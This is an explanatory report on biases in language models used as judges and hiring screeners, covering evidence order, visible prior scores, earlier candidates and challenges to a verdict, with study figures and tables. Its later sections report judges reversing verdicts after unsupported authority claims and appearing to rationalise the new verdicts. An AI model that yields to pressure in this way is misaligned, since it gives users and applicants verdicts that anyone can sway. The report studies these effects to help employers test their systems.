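Thinking may not help as much when a model has to weigh evidence instead of finding an answer. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 gave more weight to evidence that came first, both with and without its thinking mode. Testing several generations of models on the same cases, with the same timing and amount of reasoning, would show whether a model's age itself makes a difference.

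### When the first evidence counts more

The Qwen3 result also shows that models don't always favour the latest evidence. In that experiment, researchers placed the same piece of scientific evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list of ten, with neutral filler in the same order in the other nine places. In four model set-ups, the evidence changed the model's stated belief more when it came first than it did on average in the three later places.

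This design solves a problem that Bessis and colleagues acknowledge in their study. When they reversed the two halves of a case, they changed both the evidence's position in the prompt and what the model had read before it. With neutral filler, only the evidence's position can explain the difference. However, filler never contradicts the evidence, whereas the two halves of a criminal case contradict each other.

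Conflicting evidence doesn't always lead to recency either. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) gave contradictory evidence to seven models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). All seven relied most on the evidence that came first, regardless of its content. The paper attributes this to an inherent preference for early evidence in the models' architecture, but that explanation is hard to reconcile with the recency that Bessis and colleagues found in both GPT models.

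A model's final judgement can depend on the order in which it sees the evidence. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the language model could reach different final estimates when the same observations came in a different order, while a standard statistical method reached the same estimate in any order. The length of the material may also matter. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) measures length as a share of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. A test on two-page applications may therefore not predict how the same model treats a two-hundred-page file.

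### The same adjectives in a different order

The test closest to hiring used lists of adjectives like those in Asch's 1946 experiment. Hämäläinen (2025), in *On Psychology of AI*, created 200 pairs of imaginary candidates. Both candidates in a pair had the same three positive and three negative adjectives, but one list began with the positive ones and the other with the negative ones. One candidate might be "humorous, strong, important, restrained, ungenerous, unreliable", and the other would have the same words with the last three moved to the front.

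In January 2025, Hämäläinen asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet which of two candidates to invite to an interview. The models then rated each candidate separately on a scale of 1 to 5, and Hämäläinen compared the two ratings.

| Result | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice: positive adjectives first | 65.5% | 47.5% | 0% |
| Direct choice: negative adjectives first | 31% | 47.5% | 0% |
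| Direct choice: no preference or refusal | 3.5% | 5% | 100% |
| Separate ratings: positive first scored higher | 9.5% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Separate ratings: negative first scored higher | 23% | 59% | 17.5% |
| Separate ratings: equal | 67.5% | 39.5% | 77.5% |

When GPT-4o chose directly between two candidates, it usually picked the one whose good qualities came first. But when it scored them separately and the ratings differed, it usually gave the higher rating to the one whose good qualities came last. Gemini showed no order preference in its direct choices but a strong one in its ratings.

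Claude correctly refused every direct choice between the candidates because their characteristics were identical. But when it rated the candidates separately, it gave the two different ratings in 22.5% of the same pairs. A model that treats identical candidates equally in a direct comparison may still rate them differently when it can't compare them.

In the ratings, all three models favoured the candidate whose positive adjectives came last, by 59% to 1.5% for Gemini. Random variation could explain some of the unequal ratings, but it would favour the two orders about equally. Hämäläinen suggests that models give extra weight to nearby words because they learn to predict the next one. That could account for the ratings, but not for GPT-4o's opposite preference in the direct choices.

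Asch read each group only one version of the list, so the separate ratings are closer to the original experiment. Asch's subjects gave more weight to the early words, while these models gave more weight to the late ones. The adjectives are also unusual for a job application. "Restrained" and "shrewd" are counted as negative in the experiment, although an employer looking for an accounts manager might want both.

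### What carries over to staged applications

Suppose the hospital's software asks the model to rate Joan after reading her résumé and again after her reference. If the model has a recency bias like GPT-4o's, the late reports in her reference will hurt her more than if the reference came first, and the interim rating could increase the damage. With a model that favours early evidence, the same schedule would help her.

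Using the same order for every applicant doesn't remove the problem. If everyone's reference comes last, a recency bias gives references more weight than the hospital intended. This hurts applicants whose reference is weaker than their résumé and helps those whose reference is stronger.

The criminal cases may exaggerate the effect, since half of the evidence in each case pointed towards guilt and half towards innocence. Most of Joan's file is favourable, so changing the order of several good documents may matter little. Order is more likely to matter for an applicant with both serious strengths and serious weaknesses.

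It is also unclear how GPT-4o's general rise after an interim rating would carry over to hiring. On the guilt scale, a higher number was worse for the defendant, but on a hiring scale it is usually better for the applicant. An interim rating might help Joan by pushing the model towards higher numbers, or hurt her by pushing it towards harsher judgements. Bessis and colleagues used only one scale, so their results can't distinguish these two effects. Asking for the probability of innocence instead of guilt would distinguish them.

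Adding an explanation late may not help an applicant either. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), models acting as jurors kept the same verdict about 70% to 80% of the time after reading a statement from the defendant. The verdicts that changed usually became harsher, and some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt. An unchanged verdict may be correct, because a statement may add little evidence. But if Joan wrote a letter about the late reports, the model could treat it as confirmation that they were her fault.

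In a real selection process, the interim score may also decide who goes on to the next stage. If the hospital rejects applicants after the résumé stage, a strong reference can't help them. Changing the order of the stages would then change the result even if the model had no order bias.

None of these experiments gave a model complete job applications in stages. The hospital could run a version of the Bessis test on its own past files, putting each applicant's strengths first or last, with and without an interim score. It would repeat each combination several times. It should also include a version that replaces the interim score with an unrelated question. If that question moved the final score just as much, asking for fewer interim scores would solve the problem only if the hospital also removed the extra step.

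## Do earlier scores and earlier candidates pull later judgements?

An interim rating comes from the same judge, partway through the same file. A model's context can also include a score from elsewhere, such as a previous application round, another model or an earlier stage of the software. And if the hospital evaluates several applicants in one conversation, the earlier applicants' files and verdicts are still in the context when the model reaches Joan Pritchard's file.

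### A random earlier score

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested whether a visible earlier score affects a new one. GPT-5.2 wrote 20 texts, five each in summarization, code review, creative writing and factual question answering. The texts were meant to be competent but not exceptional. Eight other models then scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

Each model scored the same texts under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained nothing about earlier evaluations. In the second, the researchers told the model that the text was a revision. In the third, they also gave it an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a "prior score" drawn at random between 0 and 3.99, so the earlier verdict was always a rejection. They ran every combination 100 times at each of four temperatures. Of the 192,000 requests, 185,271 returned a usable score.

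The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Model | Change in average score | 95% range | Change in acceptance (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.40 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.91 |
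| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.19 |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the extra information. The two rises in acceptance at the bottom of the table are small enough to be chance. Claude's range is wide because the size of the effect varied a lot between texts.

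The change in acceptance rate also depended on how many scores were close to the cut-off. Gemma's average score fell by much less than Llama 3.2 3B's, but its acceptance rate fell by almost twice as much. If GPT-4.1 would normally give Joan's application 4.2, the average shift would lower the score to about 3.8 and she would be rejected.

Model size did not reliably predict the size of the shift. Of the three Llama models, the smallest had the largest shift, but the middle one had the smallest. Temperature had little effect on the shift. Because the shift is systematic, averaging repeated runs wouldn't remove it.

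The average shift varied widely with the type of text. It was −0.338 for factual answers, −0.322 for summaries and −0.282 for creative writing, but only −0.047 for code review. None of the texts was a job application, and the shift varied too much between types for a good estimate of the figure for résumés.

Texts with scores close to 5 have more room to fall than to rise, but this can only partly explain the drop in scores at most. To check, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of model and text where the average score without any history was between 3 and 4.5. The score fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.227.

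### Is it the number or the label?

If the earlier score itself acts as an anchor, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9. To test this, Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one of the creative texts with an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. The text's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it was marked as a revision, and 4.36 with the attempt number and earlier score.

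The value of the earlier score made almost no difference. Kapetanovic and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-4.1 assigned to each possible first digit of its score, a method that *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) applies to anchoring more generally. With no history, the probability was 93% for a 5 and 7% for a 4. With any of the four earlier scores, a 4 was almost certain. They call this response threshold-like because the presence of the history changed the score, but the history's content hardly did.

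This pattern doesn't hold for every text, even with the same model. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score. An earlier score of 3.9 would lead to a new score about 0.8 points higher than an earlier score of 1.0 would. This looks much more like ordinary anchoring. Among the Llama models, only the smallest showed anything like a threshold, and its shift was small. The other two barely responded to the history on the text tested.

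The experiment also can't show how much of the effect came from the earlier score itself. The third condition added both a score and an attempt number, and a model might reasonably treat a fourth attempt as a sign of problems in the text. Kapetanovic and colleagues say that separating these explanations would require a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number. For the creative text, the revision label alone accounted for 0.20 points of the 0.64-point fall.

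All the earlier scores were also below 4, so the experiment couldn't show whether a high earlier score would raise the new one. If it would, job applicants who did well in an earlier round might gain as much as Joan would lose from her old 2.5.

### Wrong labels on real messages

The second experiment used 441 real messages from a company's marketing campaigns. People had labelled each one as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited, and these labels were treated as the right answers. An older model, Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge all the messages again.

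For the 222 messages whose old label was wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the correct label 21.6% of the time when it saw no history and 11.3% when it saw the old label. Marking the message as a revision without showing the old label made almost no difference (23.0% correct). For the other 219 messages, the researchers replaced the correct label with a randomly chosen wrong one. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without history, and it switched to the wrong label in 17 of them (10.2%) after seeing it.

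They repeated both tests with two changes to the instructions. One asked the model to write out an analysis before deciding. The other warned it to disregard earlier verdicts, attempt numbers and revision labels. Adding the two groups of messages together gives these totals:

| Instructions | Correct with no history | Correct with a wrong label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 215 (48.8%) | 175 (39.7%) |
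| Written analysis | 231 (52.4%) | 187 (42.4%) |
| Warning | 229 (51.9%) | 213 (48.3%) |

The written analysis made GPT-4.1 slightly more accurate overall but did not protect it from the wrong labels. The warning removed more than half of the loss, but it didn't make the model ignore the labels completely. In the second group, seven of the model's correct verdicts changed to the wrong label it was shown. It was still right about 163 messages both with and without the label, but only because it corrected some of its other verdicts.

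Visible labels probably do less damage in normal use than in this test, where every label shown was wrong. About half of the old model's labels were correct, and seeing those might have helped. GPT-4.1 was also no more accurate than the much smaller model it was checking, which suggests that the categories were hard to apply without knowing the company's rules.

Neither instruction worked when GPT-4.1 gave a numerical score to a summary:

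| Instructions | Score with no history | Score with history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 |
| Written analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 |

The analysis seems to have made the bias worse because it raised the score without history, which widened the gap. The score with history was almost the same as under the ordinary instructions. With the warning, the value of the earlier score stopped mattering, but the new score still fell by about as much as before. These figures come from a single text, so they are weak evidence of how well either instruction would work elsewhere. Leaving an irrelevant score out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable than telling the model to ignore it.

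### When one criterion affects the next

Leaving out old scores does not help if the model produces the earlier scores in the same answer. To save money, a hospital might ask for marks for experience, communication and reliability in one answer. When the model marks reliability, its marks for the other two are already part of the text it is continuing.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found signs that earlier scores pull later ones in two models from 2023. GPT-4 scored summaries of news articles for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, where 1 means that one score perfectly predicts the other. For human experts, the correlation was 0.315. A summary can be well organised and still get the facts wrong, so GPT-4 was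 hardly scoring coherence and consistency as separate qualities.

Another reason for the difference is that the human experts gave nearly all the summaries high marks for consistency, which tends to lower the correlation. GPT-4 may also have formed one overall impression of each summary and used it for every criterion, in which case the scores would have matched even if it had given them separately.

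A second test comes closer to isolating the effect of earlier scores. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score the same four criteria, with coherence placed first, second, third or fourth. The rank agreement between its coherence scores and the experts' was 0.400, 0.391, 0.359 and 0.368 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scores were slightly less accurate when other scores came before them, though the decline was not quite steady.

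Scoring each criterion in a separate request avoids the problem but costs more. An employer who can't afford that can at least reverse the order of the criteria and see whether the marks change. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses this kind of reversal to check whether models that rate online comments become stricter across a whole set of questions.

### How human interviewers react to the previous candidate

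Human interviewers tend to be harder on a candidate who follows a good one. This contrast effect pulls judgements in the opposite direction to anchoring. The best field evidence is from *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024), which analysed 29,466 interviews for a prestigious German study grant and 8,423 for jobs and internships at a consulting company.

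In the grant interviews, 37% of candidates got a yes vote. A yes for the previous candidate lowered the next one's chance of a yes by about 6 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. At the consulting company, where 31% got a yes, a yes for the previous candidate lowered the next one's chance by about 13 points, or 40% in relative terms.

Because an interviewer's own votes are not ideal for measuring how good the previous candidate was, Radbruch and Schiprowski also used ratings from other assessors, who had met that candidate independently and after different people. The organisers had assigned candidates to interviewers and time slots more or less at random, so good candidates were no more likely to follow weak ones. The effect remained. Following a better candidate hurt a person's assessment about a quarter as much as being worse by the same amount in the grant interviews, and nearly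 half as much at the consulting company.

Even though every candidate had three assessments, each extra yes given to the people interviewed just before a candidate cut that candidate's chance of ultimately getting a grant or a job by about 20%.

The other candidates an interviewer saw also had an influence, but the previous one had about three times as much as the average. The effect was stronger when the two candidates were similar, for example in gender and field of study. It was about half as large after a break of an hour or more and close to zero overnight. The effect was just as strong in interviewers with years of experience as in new ones, and when the grant programme gave its interviewers information about the problem, their behaviour did not improve.

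Radbruch and Schiprowski explain this through memory. Interviewers judge each candidate against the ones who come to mind, who tend to be recent and similar to the current one. The data did not fit simple versions of another possible explanation, the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a run of good candidates to end.

Even a careful judge with a perfect memory would have some difficulty scoring candidates one at a time. Wang and Pananjady (2022) point out in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* that the first candidates are the hardest to score because the judge doesn't yet know how good the rest will be. In their model, a score depends on the candidate's place in the sequence and rank among those seen so far.

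A simple case shows what this does. Suppose the judge tries to guess where each person will finish in the whole field, from 0 for the bottom to 1 for the top, and the order is random. If someone ranks r-th from the bottom among the first t candidates, the best guess is:

r/(t + 1)

The first candidate always gets ½, because there is nobody to compare them with. In fourth place in the order, the best person in the field would get ⅘ and the worst would get ⅕. Drawing lots for the order gives everyone the same chance of a good slot, but as Wang and Pananjady note, it doesn't help the person who draws a bad one.

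The direction of this bias varies, and in some settings the previous case has little effect. Wang and Pananjady cite research on courts and loan officers in which a positive decision made the next one less likely to be positive, and research on sports judging in which scores sometimes moved towards the previous athlete's. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looked at people who vote on which of two AI answers is better, or whether both are poor. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make them harsher in the next, perhaps because the two answers side by side gave them a better standard of comparison than memory did.

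### A hiring game with invented groups

Earlier candidates can also affect judgements of later ones through what a judge infers about their group. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (2025), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago gave 16 models a game that psychologists had already used with people. The player fills jobs in a fictional city whose residents belong to four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki.

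Each of the 40 rounds offers one vacancy and four applicants, one from each group. The player picks someone, learns immediately whether the hire succeeded, and tries to get as many successes as possible. There are four types of job, which people associate with warmth, competence, both or neither. Doctors count as both, lawyers as competent but not warm, childcare aides as warm but not competent, and janitors as neither. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

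Wu and colleagues measured how far each player sorted the groups into different types of job. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share of a group's hires that went to job type k, then:

stratification = 2 + Σ p<sub>k</sub> log₂ p<sub>k</sub>

The result, averaged over the four groups, is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types, 1 if each group is split evenly between two types, and 2 if each group gets only one type. Choosing at random gives about 0.25, because a group with ten or so hires will rarely be spread perfectly evenly.

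| Player | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

The leading models sorted the groups more rigidly than people did. In most cases, the sorting changed from game to game, so it came mainly from early luck rather than from associations with the groups' names. If the first Tufa doctor succeeded, for example, the model kept hiring Tufa doctors. Claude 4 Sonnet is a partial exception because, without written reasoning, its choices varied much less between games than the other models' choices did. The names or the order of the applicants may therefore explain some of its high score.

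Newer and larger models did worse than older ones from the same family. Claude 4 Sonnet's score was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku, which spread the groups about as evenly as random choice would. The models that stratified most also tended to do best on a standard test of social bias, so an employer could not have relied on that test to detect this problem.

However, the models were not making a mistake under the rules of the game. When everyone has a 90% success rate, a player who always hires a Tufa doctor does exactly as well as one who tries all four groups. The sorting harms the Weki, who never get to be doctors. When Wu and colleagues cut the success rate to 10%, so that most first attempts failed, the models tried more groups and stratification fell, reaching 0.31 for Llama 4 Maverick with written reasoning.

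In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with success rates between 75% and 90%. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly named the best group for a type of job only 26.3% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Doubling the rounds to 80 did not help. Wu and colleagues blame a lack of exploration, but the task was also very hard. Even a player who tried every group equally would see only five hires per group for each type of job in 80 rounds, far too few to tell a 90% success rate from an 85% one.

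Asking for written reasoning reduced stratification slightly, and raising the temperature did little. Telling the models to be fair helped some of them. Making diversity part of the goal, alongside successful hires, worked best. Almost every model then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would, though Gemini remained biased. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that if groups differed in their success rates, for example because of education, adding diversity to the goal could lower the number of successful hires.

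Real hiring differs from the game in ways that should weaken the effect. An employer learns whether someone was a good choice after months, not seconds, and a résumé contains far more than a group name. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered stratification by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. The danger is greatest if the hospital keeps a running record in the prompt of past hires and their results, with little else about them.

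### Successive applicants in one conversation

Nobody appears to have directly measured whether a model marks an applicant down for following a strong one in the same conversation, though several experiments have tested closely related questions.

In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) adapted student admissions prompts from *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs* (2024). The model saw student A's profile with a decision to admit or reject, then decided on student B. The effect of A's outcome on B's chances was 0.112 for GPT-4o, 0.008 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.059 for Llama 3 8B and −0.243 for Llama 3 70B. The same earlier decision therefore moved B's chances in the opposite direction with Llama 3 70B from the other three models.

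The effect also depended on the personality that He and Liu told the model to adopt. Telling GPT-4o to be agreeable tripled the effect to 0.338. All four models are now old. The experiment varied the decision about student A but not how good student A was, so it tests whether a model follows or reacts against an earlier verdict, not how it compares two applicants.

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested longer conversations with newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Twelve models gave yes-or-no judgements on whether a piece of code was ready for use, whether a comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. They judged each item either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier items. The earlier answers were mostly yes, mostly no, or evenly split.

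The most common verdict changed in 15.3% of cases when the conversation included earlier items (29.3% for code, 10.9% for comments and 6.4% for meals). Some of those changes are probably noise, but the models were very consistent in new conversations, where about 97% of repeated answers agreed with the majority. Verdicts that were already uncertain shifted most, and five earlier items had as much effect as fifty.

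The direction of the shift is unclear. Temkit concludes that earlier verdicts pushed the models towards "no", especially when most of those verdicts were negative. But by the paper's formula, the results mean that models said "yes" more often after all three kinds of history. In a separate check of the output probabilities of two small models, "yes" also became more likely after both positive and negative histories. The flip rate is the same under either reading.

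Temkit's design also mixes two influences that an employer would want to separate, the earlier verdicts and the quality of the earlier items. A history full of rejections was also full of bad items, so the models could have been responding to either or both. Unlike human interviewers, who react mainly to whoever they saw last, the models responded the same way whether the one-sided verdicts came at the start of a long conversation, at the end or throughout.

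The evidence most like a human contrast effect comes from work by Chen et al. on search results, which Temkit summarises. When a model judged the relevance of several documents in a batch, it judged later ones more strictly after seeing high-quality documents first. If the same happened with applicants, Joan would do worse after a strong rival than after a weak one.

Earlier ratings can also change how a model uses the scale. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked kimi-k2.5 and gpt-5-nano to rate, from −50 to +50, how happy they would be to gain or lose various sums of money. When each sum had its own conversation, the ratings rose steeply for small gains and then levelled off. When the models could see their previous ratings, the increases were more even on average but varied widely between simulated participants. In hiring, a model could therefore score an excellent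 applicant further above a good one late in a conversation than at the start.

To measure contrast, the hospital could have a model score Joan's file after a strong applicant in some conversations and after a weak one in others. The model would have to give no verdict on the earlier applicant, or the hospital would have to fix the same verdict in both versions. Otherwise the test would mix contrast with the pull of the earlier score, and the two could cancel out.

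Temkit advises starting a new conversation for every item, which removes the influence of earlier candidates. It also removes any benefit from seeing them, such as the more accurate ratings Rilke and Sliwka got by showing GPT-5-mini five applications at once. An employer who wants that benefit could send the whole group of applicants in one request and repeat the request several times, changing the order each time. In a running conversation, by contrast, the model always judges the first applicant before seeing the others and the last after seeing them all.

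## Does a follow-up question change the verdict?

The influences described so far come before the model's final verdict, but a recruiter can also reply afterwards. The model can then stick too firmly to an answer because it has already given it, or give too much weight to anyone who disagrees.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports both mistakes in one experiment. The researchers asked a model which of two latitudes belonged to a certain city. They then told it that another model had answered the same question, stated how accurate that adviser was (from 50% to 100%), and let the first model change its answer. The adviser did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. In half the conditions, they also replaced the first model's initial answer with "xx".

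Gemma 3 12B, the small open model studied most closely, changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden.

| Adviser's answer | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Agreed | 0% | almost 0% |
| Blank | 0% | about 12% |
| Average | 13.1% | 32.5% |

The 12% follows from the other figures in its column. When the adviser's answer was blank, the model had no new information, so those changes came from random variation and small differences in the prompt. Even these changes disappeared when the model was shown its first answer. So if a recruiter writes "Please reconsider" and the model repeats its verdict, this is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. Asking again in a new conversation is a better check.

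The model was not simply copying its first answer. When the researchers replaced its correct answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, it rejected the wrong answer 74.5% of the time. It changed its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with its own answers, and does not just anchor on any answer it sees. GPT-4o and o1-preview also stuck to their own answers more often when those answers were visible.

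### How far should disagreement move a verdict?

Suppose a model is 80% confident that B is the right answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses A. If B is right, the adviser had a 30% chance of choosing A by mistake. If A is right, the adviser had a 70% chance of choosing it. The model's confidence in B should become:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63%

The model should be less sure of B but still choose it. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. This assumes the two make mistakes independently. If both had learned some of the same mistakes, the disagreement should count for even less.

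Gemma changed its first answer far too easily when that answer was hidden. The table shows how confident Gemma had to be in its first answer to keep it at least half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence that should be enough | Confidence Gemma needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss, so its answer should have had no effect at all.

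When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In the example, confidence should fall by 17 percentage points, but a fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, and the model would switch to A. When the first answer was visible, the ratio was 2.0, after the researchers allowed for the extra confidence that came from seeing it. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence by nearly the right amount, with a ratio of 1.1.

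The two mistakes partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was on average 30 points too low when the answer was hidden, but about 9 points too high when it was visible. *BASIL* (2025) describes a similar effect in models that gave new evidence too little weight. Social pressure in the same direction as the evidence often moved them closer to the rational answer, though their reasoning had not improved.

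Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to each answer, and told the model exactly how accurate the adviser was. Joan Pritchard's hospital has no such figure for its finance director's opinion of accounts managers. The same calculation still gives a useful rule: an opinion given without reasons should overturn a confident verdict only if the person giving it has a very good record.

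### Neutral requests and challenges

Most judging tasks, unlike questions about city latitudes, have no right answer. In *Stability vs. Manipulability* (June 2026), Dutta and Moharir tested follow-ups on judges that compare pieces of writing. They used 100 pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, another set of general requests. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both already old by 2026, chose the better answer in each pair at temperature zero.

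After the first verdict on each pair, the researchers tested several follow-ups. They repeated the original request, asked the judge neutrally to reconsider, or sent one of three kinds of challenge, each favouring a particular answer. In a doubt challenge, they suggested that the verdict might be wrong but gave no evidence. In an authority challenge, they said that outside experts disagreed. In an evidence challenge, they gave reasons for preferring one of the answers.

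| Follow-up | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Same request repeated | 1% (2 of 200) |
| Neutral request to reconsider | 0% (0 of 200) |
| All challenges to the first verdict | 49% |
| Authority challenges alone | 74% |

If the three kinds of challenge were equally common, doubt and evidence together changed roughly 36% of verdicts, so an unsupported claim about experts was about twice as effective as the other two.

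Challenges also overturned verdicts more often when the choice was hard. They changed 43% of verdicts on the 83 pairs where the two judges initially agreed, and 75% on the 17 pairs where the judges initially disagreed.

A hospital that checked these judges by repeating requests would have found almost nothing wrong. A neutral follow-up would not have revealed the problem either, perhaps because the judge's first answer was still in its context, as in the Kumaran experiment.

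### When challenges support either answer

In the test that produced the 49%, the challenge always argued against the first verdict, so any change was also a move towards the answer the challenge argued for. The test therefore couldn't show whether the judge was following the challenger or was just more likely to change its verdict after any follow-up.

In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer each challenge would favour without regard to the judge's first verdict, so about half of the challenges supported that verdict. The share of verdicts that changed fell to 19.4%, and to 31.7% for authority challenges.

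Some of this fall is expected, because a challenge that agrees with the verdict gives no reason to change it. If opposing challenges had still changed 49% of verdicts and supporting ones had changed none, the overall rate would have been about 24%, with every change towards the favoured answer.

The judges did something else. They chose the favoured answer 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge, so the challenges produced no net movement towards it. If u is the share of all verdicts that moved towards the favoured answer and v is the share that moved away from it, then:

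u + v = 19.4%

u − v = −1.8%

This gives 8.8% of verdicts changing towards the challenge's position and 10.6% changing away from it, assuming neutral requests again left the first verdicts unchanged. Opposing challenges therefore changed about 18% of the verdicts they opposed, far below the 49% in the first test. Supporting challenges changed about 21% of the verdicts they supported, which is hard to explain as deference to the user.

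The wording may be partly responsible, because a message saying that experts disagree could be confusing when it then favours the answer the judge has already chosen. The two tests may also have differed in other ways, since the judges' first verdicts matched human preferences 67% of the time in one and 63.7% in the other. The 49% comes from one deliberately adversarial test, so it is best not treated as the rate to expect whenever someone disputes a verdict.

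### Susceptibility, steering and robustness

Dutta and Moharir turn these results into three measures. Persuasion susceptibility (PS) is the probability that the verdict after a challenge differs from the first one. Directional steering (DS) is how much more often the judge chooses the favoured answer after a challenge than after a neutral request. They count a negative result as zero. The Evaluation Robustness Score combines the two:

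ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS)

A score of 1 means challenges never change anything. In the second test, PS was 0.194 and DS was zero, which gives a score of 0.903. In the first test, every change counted as both a reversal and a move towards the favoured answer, so the score was 0.51.

Two judges can get the same combined score for different reasons. Suppose one judge always adopts the answer that the challenge favours, and the challenges favour each answer equally often. Half of its verdicts change, so its susceptibility is 0.5. Its steering is also 0.5, so it scores 0.5. A second judge reverses every verdict whatever the challenge says. Its susceptibility is 1 and its steering is zero, so it also scores 0.5. A recruiter could get the first judge to choose any candidate just by naming that candidate. The second judge is also useless, because any challenge reverses its verdict. An employer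 should therefore look at susceptibility and steering separately.

### Were the new verdicts better?

Human preferences were available for 86 of the pairs. When a verdict changed in the first test, it moved away from the human preference 64% of the time. Dutta and Moharir call changes in that direction harmful.

That percentage depends heavily on how often the judges were right before they were challenged. They initially agreed with people on 68% of the pairs. Challenges changed 45% of the verdicts that matched the human preference and 54% of those that did not. If the judges had changed verdicts at random, 68% of the changes would have been harmful. The actual share was slightly lower, so the judges could tell good verdicts from bad ones only slightly better than chance.

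Authority challenges reduced agreement with people from 67% to 48% in the first test, but only from 63.7% to 60.5% in the second. Rankings also changed more in the first test, where six of the eight systems that had written the answers changed places after the hostile challenges. In the second test, the ranking of the six named systems did not change when all the challenges were combined.

Human preference is also an imperfect standard. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that simple predictors using only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Some of the "harmful" changes may therefore have moved the verdict away from an answer that merely looked better.

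### Confidence and new reasons

The judges' stated confidence was always between 70 and 100 out of 100. Dutta and Moharir conclude that it could not be used to identify verdicts that were easy to overturn. The range alone doesn't prove this, since verdicts with a confidence of 75 might change more often than those with 95. But an employer who accepted every verdict with a confidence of at least 70 would have filtered out none of them.

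Confidence measured from a model's output probabilities may be more useful than the number a model writes when asked how sure it is, which may reflect something different. In the Kumaran experiment, Gemma was less likely to change an answer when its probability-based confidence was high.

When judges changed a verdict in the first test, their stated confidence in the new verdict was lower than in the old one in 81% of cases, by 4.9 points on average. Authority challenges changed the most verdicts and also caused the largest average fall in confidence, at 7.1 points.

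The judges also wrote new reasons. The overlap between the old and new explanations averaged 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 37% of cases it was below 0.2. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges were rationalising, but a judge that had found a real mistake would also need to write a different explanation, so low overlap doesn't show which of these happened.

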